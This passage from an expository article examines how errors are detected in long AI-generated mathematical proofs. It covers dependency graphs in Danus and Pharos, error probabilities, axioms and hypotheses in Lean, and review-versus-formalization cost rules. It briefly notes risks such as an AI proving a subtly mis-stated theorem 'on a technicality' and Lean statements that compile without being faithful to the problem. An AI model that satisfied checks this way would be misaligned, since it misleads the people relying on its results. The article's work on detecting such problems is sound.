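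Comparator and additional kernels can't detect silent repair, because the code is correct. One possible remedy is to translate the Lean proof back into ordinary language. Bastounis and colleagues object that somebody must then check that the translation is faithful and that its reasoning matches the original proof. Authors could avoid the second check by publishing the translation in place of the original, but they would still need to check that it describes the code correctly.

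Bastounis and colleagues recommend that written proofs go through the usual peer review even when they come with Lean code. Formalizers could make that review easier by listing every step they added, weakened or replaced, so the authors can correct the paper and referees know where to look first.

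## What happens when later results rest on a step nobody has checked?

A theorem in a long AI-written proof may rely on hundreds of earlier lemmas. If one of those lemmas is false, every result that uses it loses its proof, even if the later arguments are sound. The same thing happens if a cited theorem or a definition is wrong.

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe Danus, a system in which several AI agents build long informal proofs from shared lemmas. Danus records which lemmas each proof uses, so its runs are useful for studying how errors spread.

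### Who may submit and who may judge

Danus keeps its lemmas in a dependency graph. Each entry, called a *fact*, is a statement with an informal proof that an AI verifier has accepted. No proof assistant checks the proof, so the statement can still be false.

Three kinds of agent work on the graph:

- The main agent plans the search and gives the workers their tasks. It cannot add facts.
- The workers, usually three to nine of them, look for proofs. A worker submits one statement at a time, with its proof and a list of the facts that the proof uses.
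- The verifier, which Danus takes over from Rethlas, accepts or rejects each submission. A fresh copy judges each one and can look up the facts it uses.

According to Liu's notes, the software enforces these roles by giving each agent only certain tools. The main agent has no command for submitting a fact, so it can't put its own guesses into the graph, even if it ignores its instructions. Plans, examples and dead ends go into a separate memory, and nothing stored there counts as proven.

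Workers don't recheck the facts they use, so they can extend a very long proof after reading only a few statements. But they will also build on a false fact as readily as a true one. Liu and colleagues therefore call the verifier's precision the "load-bearing assumption" of the design.

If a fact turns out to be wrong, Danus *revokes* it, removing it and every fact that relies on it, directly or through other facts. Suppose the verifier had accepted the false lemma that the sum of two positive irrational numbers is irrational. A second fact, that √2 + √3 is irrational, relies on the lemma, and a third, that (√2 + √3)/2 is irrational, relies on the second. Revoking the lemma removes all three facts, although the last two are true. A worker would then have to prove those two another way, for example by squaring.

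Revocation starts only after somebody notices an error. It was needed once in the six case studies that Liu and colleagues report. Danus had proved a conjecture about singularities, which are points where a shape defined by equations is not smooth. Human experts read the finished manuscript and found that one of its sources defined "nilpotent" incorrectly. Danus revoked 23 facts, found a correct source and rebuilt the proof. The verifier had missed the problem because it treats cited sources as correct.

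### The matroid run and the Pharos run

The largest of the six runs was on the matroid problem that Rethlas had failed to solve in three attempts. Seven workers produced 3,157 facts over about five days. The graph of these facts has 8,616 dependencies, an average of 2.7 per fact, and the longest chains are 54 facts deep.

Most of these facts play no part in the final proof. According to Liu's notes, the main theorem needs 499 of them. Liu and colleagues give 664, as do Cheng, Liu and Gao (2026) in *Tangent classes of matroids and wonderful compactifications*, which presents the theorem. None of these sources explains the difference. The 499 may be an earlier count, because Danus first proved a weaker version of the theorem and extended it after the human authors pointed this out. Correcting that mistake didn't require revoking any facts. They could all be true, even though the one Danus had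 taken as its goal was not the theorem the humans wanted.

Pharos, which replaced Danus in September 2026, keeps Danus's graph and verifier but is designed for stronger models. According to Liu's notes, its workers spend one to two hours on each fact, compared with about ten minutes in Danus. In one 20-hour run, Pharos found a new proof of the Hartshorne conjecture, a known result in algebraic geometry. The run produced 273 facts, only four of which the final proof uses. Pharos revoked one of the 273 and then proved it again.

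### How likely is a false fact?

Suppose that each accepted fact has a probability *e* of being false, independently of the others. A proof that uses *n* facts contains no false ones with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, so it contains at least one with probability

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

The matroid proof has 499 facts. The chance that at least one of them is false is about 39% if the verifier is wrong about 0.1% of the facts it accepts, and 99% if it is wrong about 1%. A verifier with the 1% error rate would be excellent for checking single lemmas, but it would almost certainly accept a false fact somewhere in this proof.

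The table applies the formula to the runs with a published count of the facts that the theorem relies on.

| Run | Facts accepted | Facts used | Chance of a false one if e = 0.1% | If e = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matroids, higher count | 3,157 | 664 | 49% | 99.9% |
| Matroids, lower count | 3,157 | 499 | 39% | 99% |
| Index conjecture for foliations | 784 | 77 | 7% | 54% |
| Growth of the Matryoshka numbers | 100 | 37 | 4% | 31% |
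| Singularities | 687 | about 10 | 1% | 10% |
| Hartshorne conjecture (Pharos) | 273 | 4 | 0.4% | 4% |

The formula doesn't include the depth of the chains, so a proof with 499 facts in one long chain is as likely to contain a false one as a proof with 499 facts that don't rest on one another. Depth does affect how much is lost, because a false fact at the bottom of a long chain leaves every fact above it unproven.

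For a 95% chance that the 499-fact proof contains no false facts, e would have to be about 0.01%. Showing that a verifier is that accurate would be hard. Even if people checked 10,000 accepted facts and found no errors, the true rate could easily be 0.02%. They would have to check about 30,000 accepted facts without finding an error to be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.01%.

Liu and colleagues report that the verifier produced "essentially no false positives" on their problems, but they don't estimate e. Their human experts checked the finished papers, which show only part of the graph. In the matroid paper, 629 of the 664 facts never appear as explicit statements.

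### Where the calculation goes wrong

False facts are correlated. The wrong definition of "nilpotent" led to 23 revocations at once, and a verifier that misses one kind of mistake tends to miss it each time. Suppose e is still 0.1% on average, but false facts always come in groups of ten with a shared bad source. The chance that a 499-fact proof contains any false fact then drops from 39% to about 5%. But a proof with one false fact has ten, so repairing it takes more work.

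The final proof probably contains a higher share of false facts than the graph as a whole. A false statement can make later results easier to prove, because it implies other false statements or true ones that would otherwise be hard to prove. Agents looking for a route to the theorem may therefore be more likely to use false facts than true ones.

Many errors can also be repaired. In the matroid paper, the human authors found that the argument for Lemma 8.7 was incomplete, but the lemma is true and has a short proof, so the theorem still holds. Suppose 1% of accepted facts have a faulty proof, but nine out of ten of those facts are true and somebody can prove them properly. The chance that the 499-fact proof contains a false fact is then 39%, not 99%.

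If a fact in the final proof turned out to be false, Danus might be able to switch to another route. Of the matroid facts that the final proof doesn't use, Cheng, Liu and Gao classify 229 as valid alternative derivations, some of which reach the paper's main conclusions by independent routes. But switching wouldn't help if the new route relied on the same false fact.

The number of facts depends on how finely the agents divide the proof, so a proof with fewer facts isn't necessarily safer. Pharos's proof has only four facts, but they are harder than those in the matroid proof and probably have longer proofs, which leaves more room for mistakes. If each had a 12% chance of being false, the proof would be about as risky as one with 499 facts at 0.1% each. The formula can be used to compare verifiers on the same graph, but not to show that Pharos is more reliable than Danus.

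### Cited results as axioms

Almost every research proof relies on earlier papers. A formal project can declare a cited result as an axiom, which makes the final theorem conditional on that result being true. Lean checks that the theorem follows from the cited result, but doesn't check the cited result itself.

The false lemma about irrational sums shows how easily an unchecked step can be hidden. Suppose the AI's draft attributes the lemma to an old paper, so the formalizer changes `theorem` to `axiom` in the Lean skeleton and deletes the `sorry`. The file now compiles without warnings, and `#print axioms root_sum` lists `sum_irrational` where it used to list `sorryAx`. The project looks more finished, although nobody has proved anything new.

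A false axiom is worse than a missing proof because it can make Lean's logic inconsistent. For example, suppose an axiom states that the sum of two irrational numbers is irrational. Applied to √2 and 2 − √2, it proves that 2 is irrational, which contradicts Mathlib's proof that 2 is rational. Lean can prove any statement from that contradiction, so a proof that relies on the axiom is no evidence for its theorem, however many correct steps it contains.

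The formalizer could instead make the cited result a hypothesis of the theorem, so that the formal statement begins with "if this result holds". The mathematical content is the same, but `#print axioms` won't list the hypothesis, so a reader who runs only that command could mistake a conditional theorem for an unconditional one. Checking what a project assumes therefore requires both running the command and reading the statement.

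*Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, from a university course, teaches students to use `#print axioms` to tell a complete proof from a conditional one. They still have to look at each axiom the command lists. An axiom isn't safe just because it comes with Lean, since Lean's reference manual includes `sorryAx` among its seven standard axioms.

The autoformalization system Theo accepts a cited result as an axiom only after a model has compared the formal statement with the source. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues used Theo on the main theorems of seven papers. Two papers needed no extra axioms because Theo also proved the results they cited. The other five needed one to three each.

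One of those axioms is an unproved inequality rather than a cited result. It is the bound in Lemma 2.9 of a 2025 paper by Huy Tuan Pham on covers of families of sets. The paper's proof of the bound relies on Lemma 2.6, which Theo found is false as stated. The counterexample uses the numbers from 0 to 12 and a family of eleven sets: {0, 1, 2}, {3}, {4}, ..., {12}. The inequality may still be true, but Theo couldn't prove it, so it declared the inequality as an axiom and proved the rest.

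Both of Pham's main theorems, as formalized, now rely on that axiom. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues regard the number of axioms as a measure of how self-contained a paper is. But an axiom with a published proof that experts have used for decades is much safer than one whose only published proof has failed, and both add one to the count. A reader therefore has to look up what each axiom is and where it comes from.

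### When the source doesn't support the step

A citation can be wrong even if the intended theorem is true. For example, Rethlas's proof about algebraic groups cited a survey in place of a copyrighted book. The proof addressed whether two particular maps into a group that become equivalent over a larger field must already be equivalent over the original one. Rethlas took 44 minutes to prove that they must, while GPT-5.5 Pro had produced a wrong proof.

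The proof needed Theorem C.2.15 from *Pseudo-reductive Groups* by Conrad, Gabber and Prasad. The agent searched the web for the theorem's number and found a survey by Conrad and Prasad. Theorem 5.3.2(iv) in the survey states only part of Theorem C.2.15 and cites it for the proof.

Ju and colleagues had told the verifier to check that each cited statement exists, that it applies, and that its terms mean the same thing in both places. A strict reading of the survey would have exposed the gap. The gap was easy to miss because the two theorems are linked, and anyone who followed the survey's reference would have found a theorem that does support the step.

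An axiom copied from the survey would be too weak for the next step, so that step would fail in Lean and reveal the gap. But if the axiom states what the proof needs and is merely attributed to the survey, the code compiles and the theorem is true. The only error is then the attribution, which comparing the axiom with the survey would reveal.

In the "nilpotent" case, by contrast, the source itself was wrong, so comparing the proof with it wouldn't have helped. An agent can also misread a correct source. In a run about families of singular varieties, Danus worked from a PDF and read "dimension ≥ 3" as "dimension > 3". This made the cited theorem seem weaker than it was, so Danus got stuck on the three-dimensional case but proved nothing false. The opposite misreading could have led it to apply the theorem to a case the theorem didn't cover.

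### Paper chaining

Soltani Moakhar and colleagues propose to remove these axioms later by *paper chaining*. Suppose paper B cites a theorem from paper A, and the formalization of B declares it as an axiom. When somebody formalizes paper A, the proven theorem can replace the axiom in B. People would only have to compare the theorem that A provides with the axiom that B assumes, and Lean would check the proofs in both papers.

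Theo can also work backwards through a paper's citations on its own. After formalizing the paper's proofs, it follows a second prompt to prove the cited results, then the results those proofs cite, and so on until only Mathlib's axioms are left. For OpenAI's manuscript on cycle double covers, a problem in graph theory, Theo traced two cited results to older sources and stopped at three classical theorems, the oldest published in 1912.

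Formalizing the earlier results that a proof relies on can take more work than formalizing the new argument, as happened with Jensen's theorem in the work on Anderson's question. Projects that build on one another's formalizations can share this work, because formalizing a much-cited theorem once can let many of them replace an axiom with a proof.

The two projects' definitions must also be equivalent. Suppose B's axiom is about graphs that may have several edges between the same two points, but A's formalization allows only one. A's theorem is then too weak to replace the axiom, even if both papers use the word "graph". If the definitions are equivalent but written differently, somebody has to prove it before Lean will accept the replacement.

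A successful replacement is good evidence that the axiom was sound. If the replacement fails, the author of B may have remembered a stronger theorem than A contains. With the Rethlas proof, a formalization of the survey's theorem could not have replaced an axiom stating what the proof needed, and that failure would have exposed the bad citation.

### Definitions nobody has read

Chaining results works best when many projects share the same definitions, which is one reason to build large libraries. Human experts have reviewed Mathlib's definitions, but apparently not the definitions of the sporadic groups in the AI-written library Tau Ceti. According to the Xena Project, the file that states the classification of finite simple groups imports more than 900 other Tau Ceti files.

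A wrong definition affects later results differently from a false lemma. If a library defines a certain group incorrectly, Lean can still prove true theorems about the object the code describes, but that object is not the group mathematicians have in mind. Projects that import the definition inherit the error, even though everything compiles, `#print axioms` lists nothing unusual, and there is no false theorem to retract.

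People usually notice a mistake in a definition when they try to prove something they know to be true and fail. A definition that many well-known theorems use is therefore fairly safe. A definition that one AI agent wrote for one paper hasn't been tested this way, and if the same agent also writes the theorems that use it, the whole development can be consistent but wrong.

When somebody corrects a definition, Lean reports which proofs stop compiling. But some theorems will still compile with a changed meaning, so their authors need to reread the statements as well as the error messages.

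### Which facts to check

Danus checks every fact on entry. In the matroid run, it checked five or six facts for each one that the final proof used, but checking on entry makes workers less likely to spend days building on something false. Liu warns in the notes that with a weak verifier, false lemmas pile up in the graph "like a denial-of-service attack", as workers keep using them to produce more.

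Another policy is to check only the facts that the final theorem relies on. For the matroid theorem, that would be 499 or 664 facts, about a sixth or a fifth of the graph. This policy suits checks that take too many resources to run on every fact, such as reading by an expert, formalization in Lean, or a stricter AI reviewer such as OSVerify. But by itself it lets the search go wrong for days, and the final theorem may then depend on a fact that has to be revoked.

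The two policies work well together. Suppose a quick check on entry leaves 0.1% of accepted facts false, and a stricter check of the 499 used facts then catches 60% of the false ones. The chance that the proof still contains a false fact falls from 39% to 18%, provided that the two checks don't tend to miss the same errors. If the stricter check also rejects 5% of true facts, it will raise about 25 false alarms, and somebody will have to investigate each one. Human time is scarce. Liu and colleagues say that experts often took a week or two to check results that Danus had produced in a day or two.

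A third policy is to check first the facts that the most other facts rely on. Suppose ten basic facts each support 200 later ones, while a hundred others support nothing, and 1% of both groups are false. On average, errors among the ten would leave about 20 later facts without valid support, while errors among the hundred would affect only about one fact, the false one itself. Checking the ten therefore prevents far more wasted work.

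That order reduces wasted work, but it doesn't guarantee that the final theorem is sound. A false lemma used only in the last step can still invalidate the theorem's proof, and ranking lemmas by how many results depend on them would put it near the end of the list. All the facts behind the theorem need checking before anyone relies on it, including those used only once.

The finished paper needs its own check, because turning facts into readable prose can introduce new errors. In the run on families of singular varieties, Danus's first draft stated a key lemma incorrectly, although the corresponding fact in the graph was right. The verifier rejected the draft, and Danus corrected it. Someone who formalized that draft without comparing it with the graph would have started from a false lemma.

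Facts taken from the literature should be checked early under any policy, because Danus's verifier assumes that their sources are correct. In the matroid proof, only ten of the supporting lemmas simply restate theorems from other papers. An expert could compare those ten with their sources before reading any of the new mathematics.

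## When should review come first, and when formalization?

It is better to review a batch of drafts before formalizing them if the time this is likely to save on formalizing wrong drafts outweighs the time spent reading and the loss of correct proofs rejected by mistake.

### The break-even rule

The calculation treats each draft as either sound or fatally wrong. A draft with only repairable errors counts as sound, because the formalizer can fix those errors while formalizing it. The calculation needs seven numbers.

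| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| q | Share of drafts that are fatally wrong | 0.5 |
| r | Cost of reviewing a draft | 3 hours |
| t | Reviewer's catch rate | 0.58 |
| f | Reviewer's false rejection rate | 0.05 |
| F | Cost of formalizing a sound draft | 80 hours |
| G | Time lost on a fatally wrong draft before the formalizer gives up | 40 hours |
| V | Value of a valid, formalized result | left open |

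V is in hours too. It is the most formalization time that one finished result would be worth.

Four of the example values have some basis. Liu estimates that a review takes one to five hours, the catch rate and false rejection rate are OSVerify's on First Proof problems, and Archon took 80 hours on Anderson's problem. The values of q and G are only illustrative. Nobody has published a measurement of G, and q varies greatly between systems, though 0.5 is close to the 19 rejections out of 39 in First Proof's June round.

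If the formalizer takes every draft, the average gain per draft is

(1 − q)(V − F) − qG

If a reviewer reads the drafts first and throws out the ones that fail, the average gain is

(1 − q)(1 − f)(V − F) − q(1 − t)G − r

The second amount is larger when

r < q·t·G − (1 − q)·f·(V − F)

The term q·t·G is the wasted formalization that review prevents. The last term is the value lost when the reviewer rejects a sound draft.

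With the example values, formalizing everything takes an average of 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 40 = 60 hours per draft. Reviewing first takes 49.4 hours: 3 for the review, 38 for formalizing the sound drafts that pass, and 8.4 for trying to formalize the wrong ones that pass. Two of the 10.6 hours saved are not a real gain, because they come from sound drafts that the review rejects and nobody formalizes. A fairer comparison is the time per finished formalization, which falls from 120 hours to 104.

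Reviewing first is better unless the value of the result, V, exceeds about 424 hours. Above that, the value lost by rejecting one sound draft in twenty is greater than the time the review saves. If V is below 104 hours, neither order is worthwhile.

An hour of OSVerify may not cost the same as an hour of Archon, but the gap between them is similar when measured in subscription quota. On Anderson's problem, Archon took 27 times as many hours as a review does and used at least 21 times as much quota, although the subscriptions may differ.

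The next table gives the value of V below which reviewing first is better, for other choices of q and G. "Never" means that formalizing first is better however much the result is worth.

| Fatally wrong drafts | G = 2 hours | G = 10 hours | G = 40 hours | G = 80 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | never | never | never | 116 |
| 50% | never | never | 424 | 888 |
| 90% | never | 524 | 3,656 | 7,832 |

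### When the answer flips

If wrong drafts fail in Lean after only two hours, perhaps because the first lemma is false and the formalizer quickly finds a counterexample, review takes more time than it saves. It takes three hours per draft and prevents an average of 0.5 × 0.58 × 2 = 0.58 hours of wasted work. With the other numbers unchanged, review isn't worthwhile at any value of V unless G is more than about 10 hours.

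The answer can flip the other way if the reviewer returns rejected drafts for repair. A sound draft is then no longer lost when the reviewer rejects it, because the author can answer the objection. Suppose that dealing with each rejection takes h hours, whether or not the objection was right. V drops out of the comparison, and review first pays when

r + [q·t + (1 − q)·f]·h < q·t·G

If h is 4 hours, the left side is 4.3 hours and the right side is 11.6. Reviewing first is now better even for a result worth 10,000 hours, which would have gone straight to the formalizer under the discard policy. It remains better until each rejection takes about 27 hours to deal with. This assumes that sound drafts are still sound after the author responds to the review, but an AI author may respond to a mistaken objection by weakening its theorem or replacing a correct step with a wrong one. When G is two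 hours, reviewing first is still worse even if drafts are returned, because the review alone takes longer than the work it prevents.

The original rule treats every fatally wrong draft as a total loss, but a strong formalizer may find its own proof of the theorem. Suppose it does so for 10% of the wrong drafts, at the usual 80 hours each. For someone who only wants to know that the theorem is true, discarding those drafts loses valid results, and the threshold for V drops from 424 hours to about 218. Someone who needs a correct written proof has more reason to review first, because the formalizer can succeed without anyone noticing the error in the draft.

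The rule also multiplies two averages, t and G, which is accurate only if the reviewer is equally likely to catch errors that waste a little time and errors that waste a lot. If half of the wrong drafts would waste 2 hours each and the other half 78, the average is still 40. A reviewer that catches all the 2-hour errors and 16% of the 78-hour ones has the same 58% catch rate, but it prevents only 3.6 hours of waste per draft instead of 11.6. That saving barely makes up for the time spent on review. A reviewer that is good at finding subtle errors late in a proof could therefore be more useful than one with a higher overall catch rate.

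### Putting several checks in order

When a pipeline has more than two checks, the classical rule for ordering them comes from L. G. Mitten's *An Analytic Solution to the Least Cost Testing Sequence Problem* (1960). Under this rule, tests run in increasing order of each test's cost divided by the probability that it rejects an item.

The rule follows from comparing two neighboring tests. Suppose test A takes effort a and rejects an item with probability p, and test B takes effort b and rejects an item with probability s. Running A first takes a + (1 − p)b on average, because B is needed only if the item passes A. Running B first takes b + (1 − s)a on average. Running A first therefore takes less effort when a/p is smaller than b/s.

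The table applies the rule to four checks. The figures for comparing the theorem and looking up citations are invented, and the others come from the example above.

| Check | Hours per draft | Share rejected | Hours per rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the draft's theorem with the original problem | 0.2 | 4% | 5 |
| Review the whole proof | 3 | 31.5% | 9.5 |
| Look up the cited theorems | 1 | 10% | 10 |
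| Formalize the proof | 60 | 50% | 120 |

Comparing the statements goes first even though it rejects few drafts, because it takes so little time. Formalization goes last by a wide margin.

Mitten's rule applies when every item has to pass every test, whereas the break-even rule applies when review is optional, so the two can give different answers. When G is two hours, formalizing without review takes 41 hours per draft, slightly less than the 41.4 hours for reviewing first. But if the authors intend to publish the written proof, it needs a review anyway. Review should then come first, because formalizing first and then reviewing the drafts that pass takes 42.5 hours.

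The rule also assumes that the tests are independent, so that passing one doesn't change the chance of passing another, and proof checks don't meet this assumption. After OSVerify has removed many of the wrong drafts, formalization rejects about 31% of the rest instead of 50%. The average formalization also takes longer, because a larger share of the drafts are sound and the formalizer has to finish them. Formalization's figure in the last column therefore rises from 120 to about 220 hours per rejection.

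Correlation matters even more between similar reviewers. A second review by the same model might also reject 31.5% of all drafts if it ran alone, but only 5% of those that the first review passed. It would then take 60 hours per rejection, so looking up the citations should come before it. The twelve clean AI reviews of the Manin constant proof show what repeating a check can miss. Recalculating the hours per rejection after each check, using only the drafts that have passed so far, usually gives a sensible order, though it may not be the fastest one when the tests are correlated.

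### Proofs that reading couldn't settle

Formalizing a proof has sometimes been the best next step because more reading was unlikely to help. On December 5, 2020, Peter Scholze proposed the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a project to formalize a difficult theorem that he and Dustin Clausen had proved about liquid vector spaces, which are used to bring algebraic methods into analysis. Lee cites the project as an example of formalizing a proof because its correctness is in doubt. Johan Commelin led the team, which had at least 25 members and finished on July 14, 2022.

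Scholze had read his own proof before it was formalized in Lean, so this isn't strictly a case of formalizing an unreviewed draft. But it shows when another review isn't worth doing. If the person who knows the argument best has studied it and still isn't sure, the next reader may have little chance of catching a remaining error. In the break-even rule, t is then close to zero, and even a large G doesn't justify more reading.

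Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack equal spheres, raised a different problem because it relied heavily on computer calculations that were hard to verify by hand. There were concerns about its correctness during review. Hales and many others formalized it over ten years in the Flyspeck project. Both projects took far more human labor than an AI formalization needs today, so they made sense only because the results mattered a lot to the people involved.

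Lee also gives a reason to formalize early that the break-even rule leaves out. When an informal proof is revised, somebody has to reread whatever the revision affects, whereas Lean can recheck the code automatically. A project organized by Terence Tao formalized a theorem about sets that are nearly closed under addition, with a bound of 2K¹². The mathematician Liao later lowered the exponent to 11, partly by changing a constant from 1/9 to 1/8, and the existing code apparently made this improvement easy to formalize. A proof that is expected to go through many revisions may therefore be worth formalizing sooner.

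### Short statements and quick checks

GPT-5.2 Pro wrote proofs of Erdős problems in January 2026, and Aristotle, the proof agent from the company Harmonic, formalized them. Liu says these problems are generally regarded as low-hanging fruit. Problem 728, for example, was a minor open problem that known methods could solve.

Such problems suit formalizing first because their proofs tend to be short, which keeps both F and G low. Many also have statements that a person can compare with the Lean code in a few minutes. The published successes don't show how many wrong drafts Aristotle worked on, so they can't be used to estimate q or G.

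Someone still has to read the formal theorem statement. Shortly before First Proof's February solutions came out, Terence Tao wrote that an AI-generated Lean "certificate" may be worthless if no Lean expert supervised it. One danger he named is that a subtle mistake in the theorem statement could let the AI prove it on a technicality. He considers this a particular risk when an AI also wrote the statement.

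The Jacobian conjecture is an even better case for going straight to a computer. A polynomial map takes a point and returns another whose coordinates are polynomials in the original ones. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches volume near each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first one. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample found with Claude Fable. It sends the point (x, y, z) to the point with these coordinates:

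- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is always −2, but the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. Anyone can check this by hand. At the second point, xy = −3/2, so the first coordinate of the image is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, and the third is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. Calculating the determinant takes more algebra, but a computer can do it easily.

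Someone had verified the counterexample by the time Kevin Buzzard woke up in London the next morning, according to *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026). Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz formalized it in Isabelle within a day, using AI to help with the code (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026). They proved both facts about the map, then added unchanged coordinates to get a counterexample in every higher dimension. The two-dimensional conjecture, which Liu says is the one experts mostly care about, remains open.

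Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* points out that the counterexample is remarkably simple, and that the difficulty seems to have been in finding it. There was hardly any written argument to review. A failed formalization would also have been informative, because Isabelle proves the determinant formula in Ramos and colleagues' code by expanding polynomials and comparing the results. If a coefficient had been wrong, the two sides would not have matched, which would have shown that the formula was false rather than just hard to prove.

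### The Riemann hypothesis

In the most extreme and most recent case, on November 20, 2026, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude, as 17 million lines of Lean with a short note but no conventional paper. The hypothesis is that every zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, apart from the known zeros at negative even numbers. The zeros determine how irregularly the prime numbers are distributed.

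The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers Buzzard's four questions in turn:

1. The formal statement was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves Mathlib's statement. They compared it with a separate file that imports only Mathlib.
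4. Several independently written kernels accepted the exported proof. The export contains no executable code, so nothing malicious in the original files could have interfered with this check.

The formal statement is short, and people had reviewed it before this proof existed. That removes the danger Tao described, in which an AI writes a convenient statement and then proves it. A result that needed thousands of lines of new definitions would not have this advantage.

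The final checks were quick for a proof of this size. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the kernel nanoda accepted the proof in under 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and con-leche accepted it in just over three minutes on 64. Rubinstein (2026) reports checking the code separately at the University of Waterloo in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. All 175,187 modules compiled, and the main theorems relied only on the three standard axioms.

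Informal review was hardly an option for the AI proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, because the written version is about 60,000 pages long. (Alpöge first put it at over 250,000 pages, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, but later admitted that this was a joke.) If OSVerify took three hours for every 30 pages, it would need 6,000 hours to review the whole proof. Even then, a reviewer that misses a substantial share of errors couldn't give much confidence in an argument with so many steps.

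The one day taken for certification doesn't measure how long it took to formalize the proof. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a timeline that starts on October 6 and ends with the proof of a more general result on November 16. The timeline doesn't separate the hours spent on mathematics from those spent on Lean, so it gives no figure for F. It also doesn't show whether AI reviewers checked parts of the argument before Claude formalized them. The case does show that a finished formal proof can settle whether a theorem is true when nobody can review the informal argument.

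The first version of the code was also far longer than necessary. On November 25, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, released a version with about 76,000 lines, less than 1% of the original length. Rubinstein found that it proves the same five theorems, and all six kernels accepted it. Because the proof had been formalized first, the people shortening it could start from a version that everyone already knew was valid.

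### When a formal check gives no verdict

Formalization is usually less decisive than its famous successes suggest. A completed proof settles the formal statement, but an attempt can end with neither a proof nor a counterexample. Even the Riemann checks included some inconclusive results. Two older kernels couldn't process the proof because they didn't support one of its definitions, and another reached its step limit on five files. Newer versions or higher limits resolved these problems, and Sutherland recorded none of them as rejections.

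Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning*, measured how often this happens when Lean is used to judge AI answers to competition-style problems. Their test had five steps:

1. A model wrote 32 solutions to each of 378 problems.
2. The system grouped solutions with the same final answer, treating 1/2 and 0.5, for example, as equal.
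3. Another model translated the problem and each of the four most common answers into Lean.
4. A prover tried to prove the resulting statements.
5. The system selected the most common answer that had a proof.

Lean proved at least one answer for only 28% of the problems when the formalizer was a general coding model, but for 79% when it was a model of similar size trained for theorem proving. A larger version of the specialized model reached 64%, so size alone didn't help.

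These were small models, and the strongest formalizers of late 2026 can do much more. The percentages also concern final answers to fairly short problems, not research proofs. But in both settings there may be no verdict, either because the formalizer produces no statement that Lean can interpret or because the prover fails to prove a true one.

Counting every missing Lean proof as a rejection can mean rejecting many sound drafts. A formalizer that finishes 79% of sound drafts would have a false rejection rate of 21%, and one that finishes 28% would have a rate of 72%. OSVerify capped this rate at 5%. Bourigault and colleagues therefore call an answer without a proof unresolved rather than wrong.

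Some proofs compiled but didn't prove the original problem. The team examined 45 of the 314 proved statements by hand and estimated that only about 43% of all 314 were faithful to the problem. The estimate is rough because one person did the audit. For one problem with the answer 129, the Lean statement was only that some number greater than 125 equals 129, which is true but leaves out the condition that made 129 the answer.

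The selected answer was most reliable when Lean had proved the answers that most of the 32 solutions gave. It was correct 96% of the time when the proved answers accounted for at least three quarters of the solutions, but only 20% of the time when they accounted for less than a quarter, although there were just ten such cases. When Lean proved an answer that few solutions gave, the formalizer had often mistranslated the problem.

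The system works better when it can abstain. With the specialized formalizer, it accepted about 48% of the answers, and 98% of those were correct. Choosing the most common answer, without Lean, gave the correct answer on 91% of all the problems. Lean therefore identified a group of especially reliable answers, but the rest still needed another kind of check.

The break-even rule assumes that the formalizer finishes every sound draft. If it finishes only some, a mistaken rejection by the reviewer does less harm, because that draft might never have led to a formal proof anyway. A low rate of successful formalization is therefore a reason to review first, especially in areas that Mathlib barely covers.

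### What reading offers

Review doesn't require a formal library, and a reviewer that rejects a proof can normally point to the step it objects to. *PaperFormalizer*'s reviewing agent found five false results in one statistics paper before the system had written any Lean. A counterexample to a proposition is much more useful to an author than a formalization that has stalled for a day.

The best examples of checking a proof by computer before reviewing it also had unusually trustworthy statements. The Jacobian counterexample consists of three polynomials, and the statement of the Riemann hypothesis came from Mathlib. If a draft introduces its own definitions, somebody should compare them with the original problem before the draft is formalized.

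Someone still has to review the whole proof if people want to understand it or reuse its methods. Rubinstein has been writing a guide to the Riemann proof with Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini. The second version, dated November 22, is 265 pages long and reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims, none of which it proves outright. The theorem had passed every formal check by then, but mathematicians still had no complete, readable proof to review.

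## How can formal work be arranged so that a false step shows early?

The best way to expose a false lemma early is to test it before trying to prove it. Lean can check whether a theorem follows from its lemmas while their proofs are still `sorry`, which catches lemmas that are too weak to prove the theorem. This check doesn't catch lemmas that are too strong to be true, such as the one about irrational sums. Catching those early takes a critical reader or a search for counterexamples.

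### How Theo orders its work

Theo, the system that alternates between reading and compiling, starts with the definitions that Mathlib lacks, because every later statement depends on them. One agent lists well-known facts about the new concept. Several others each write a definition and try to prove those facts from it. Theo keeps the best candidate based on how many facts its agent proved, how well it matches the text and how short it is. If none is good enough, Theo generates more candidates.

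Suppose Mathlib had no definition of an irrational number, and an agent defined one as any number that isn't whole. The agent could still prove that √2 is irrational, but it would fail to prove that 1/2 is not irrational, and that failure would expose the mistake. Testing a definition by proving known facts about it therefore depends on choosing the right facts. A correct definition can also fail the test if the prover is weak or the definition is awkward to use.

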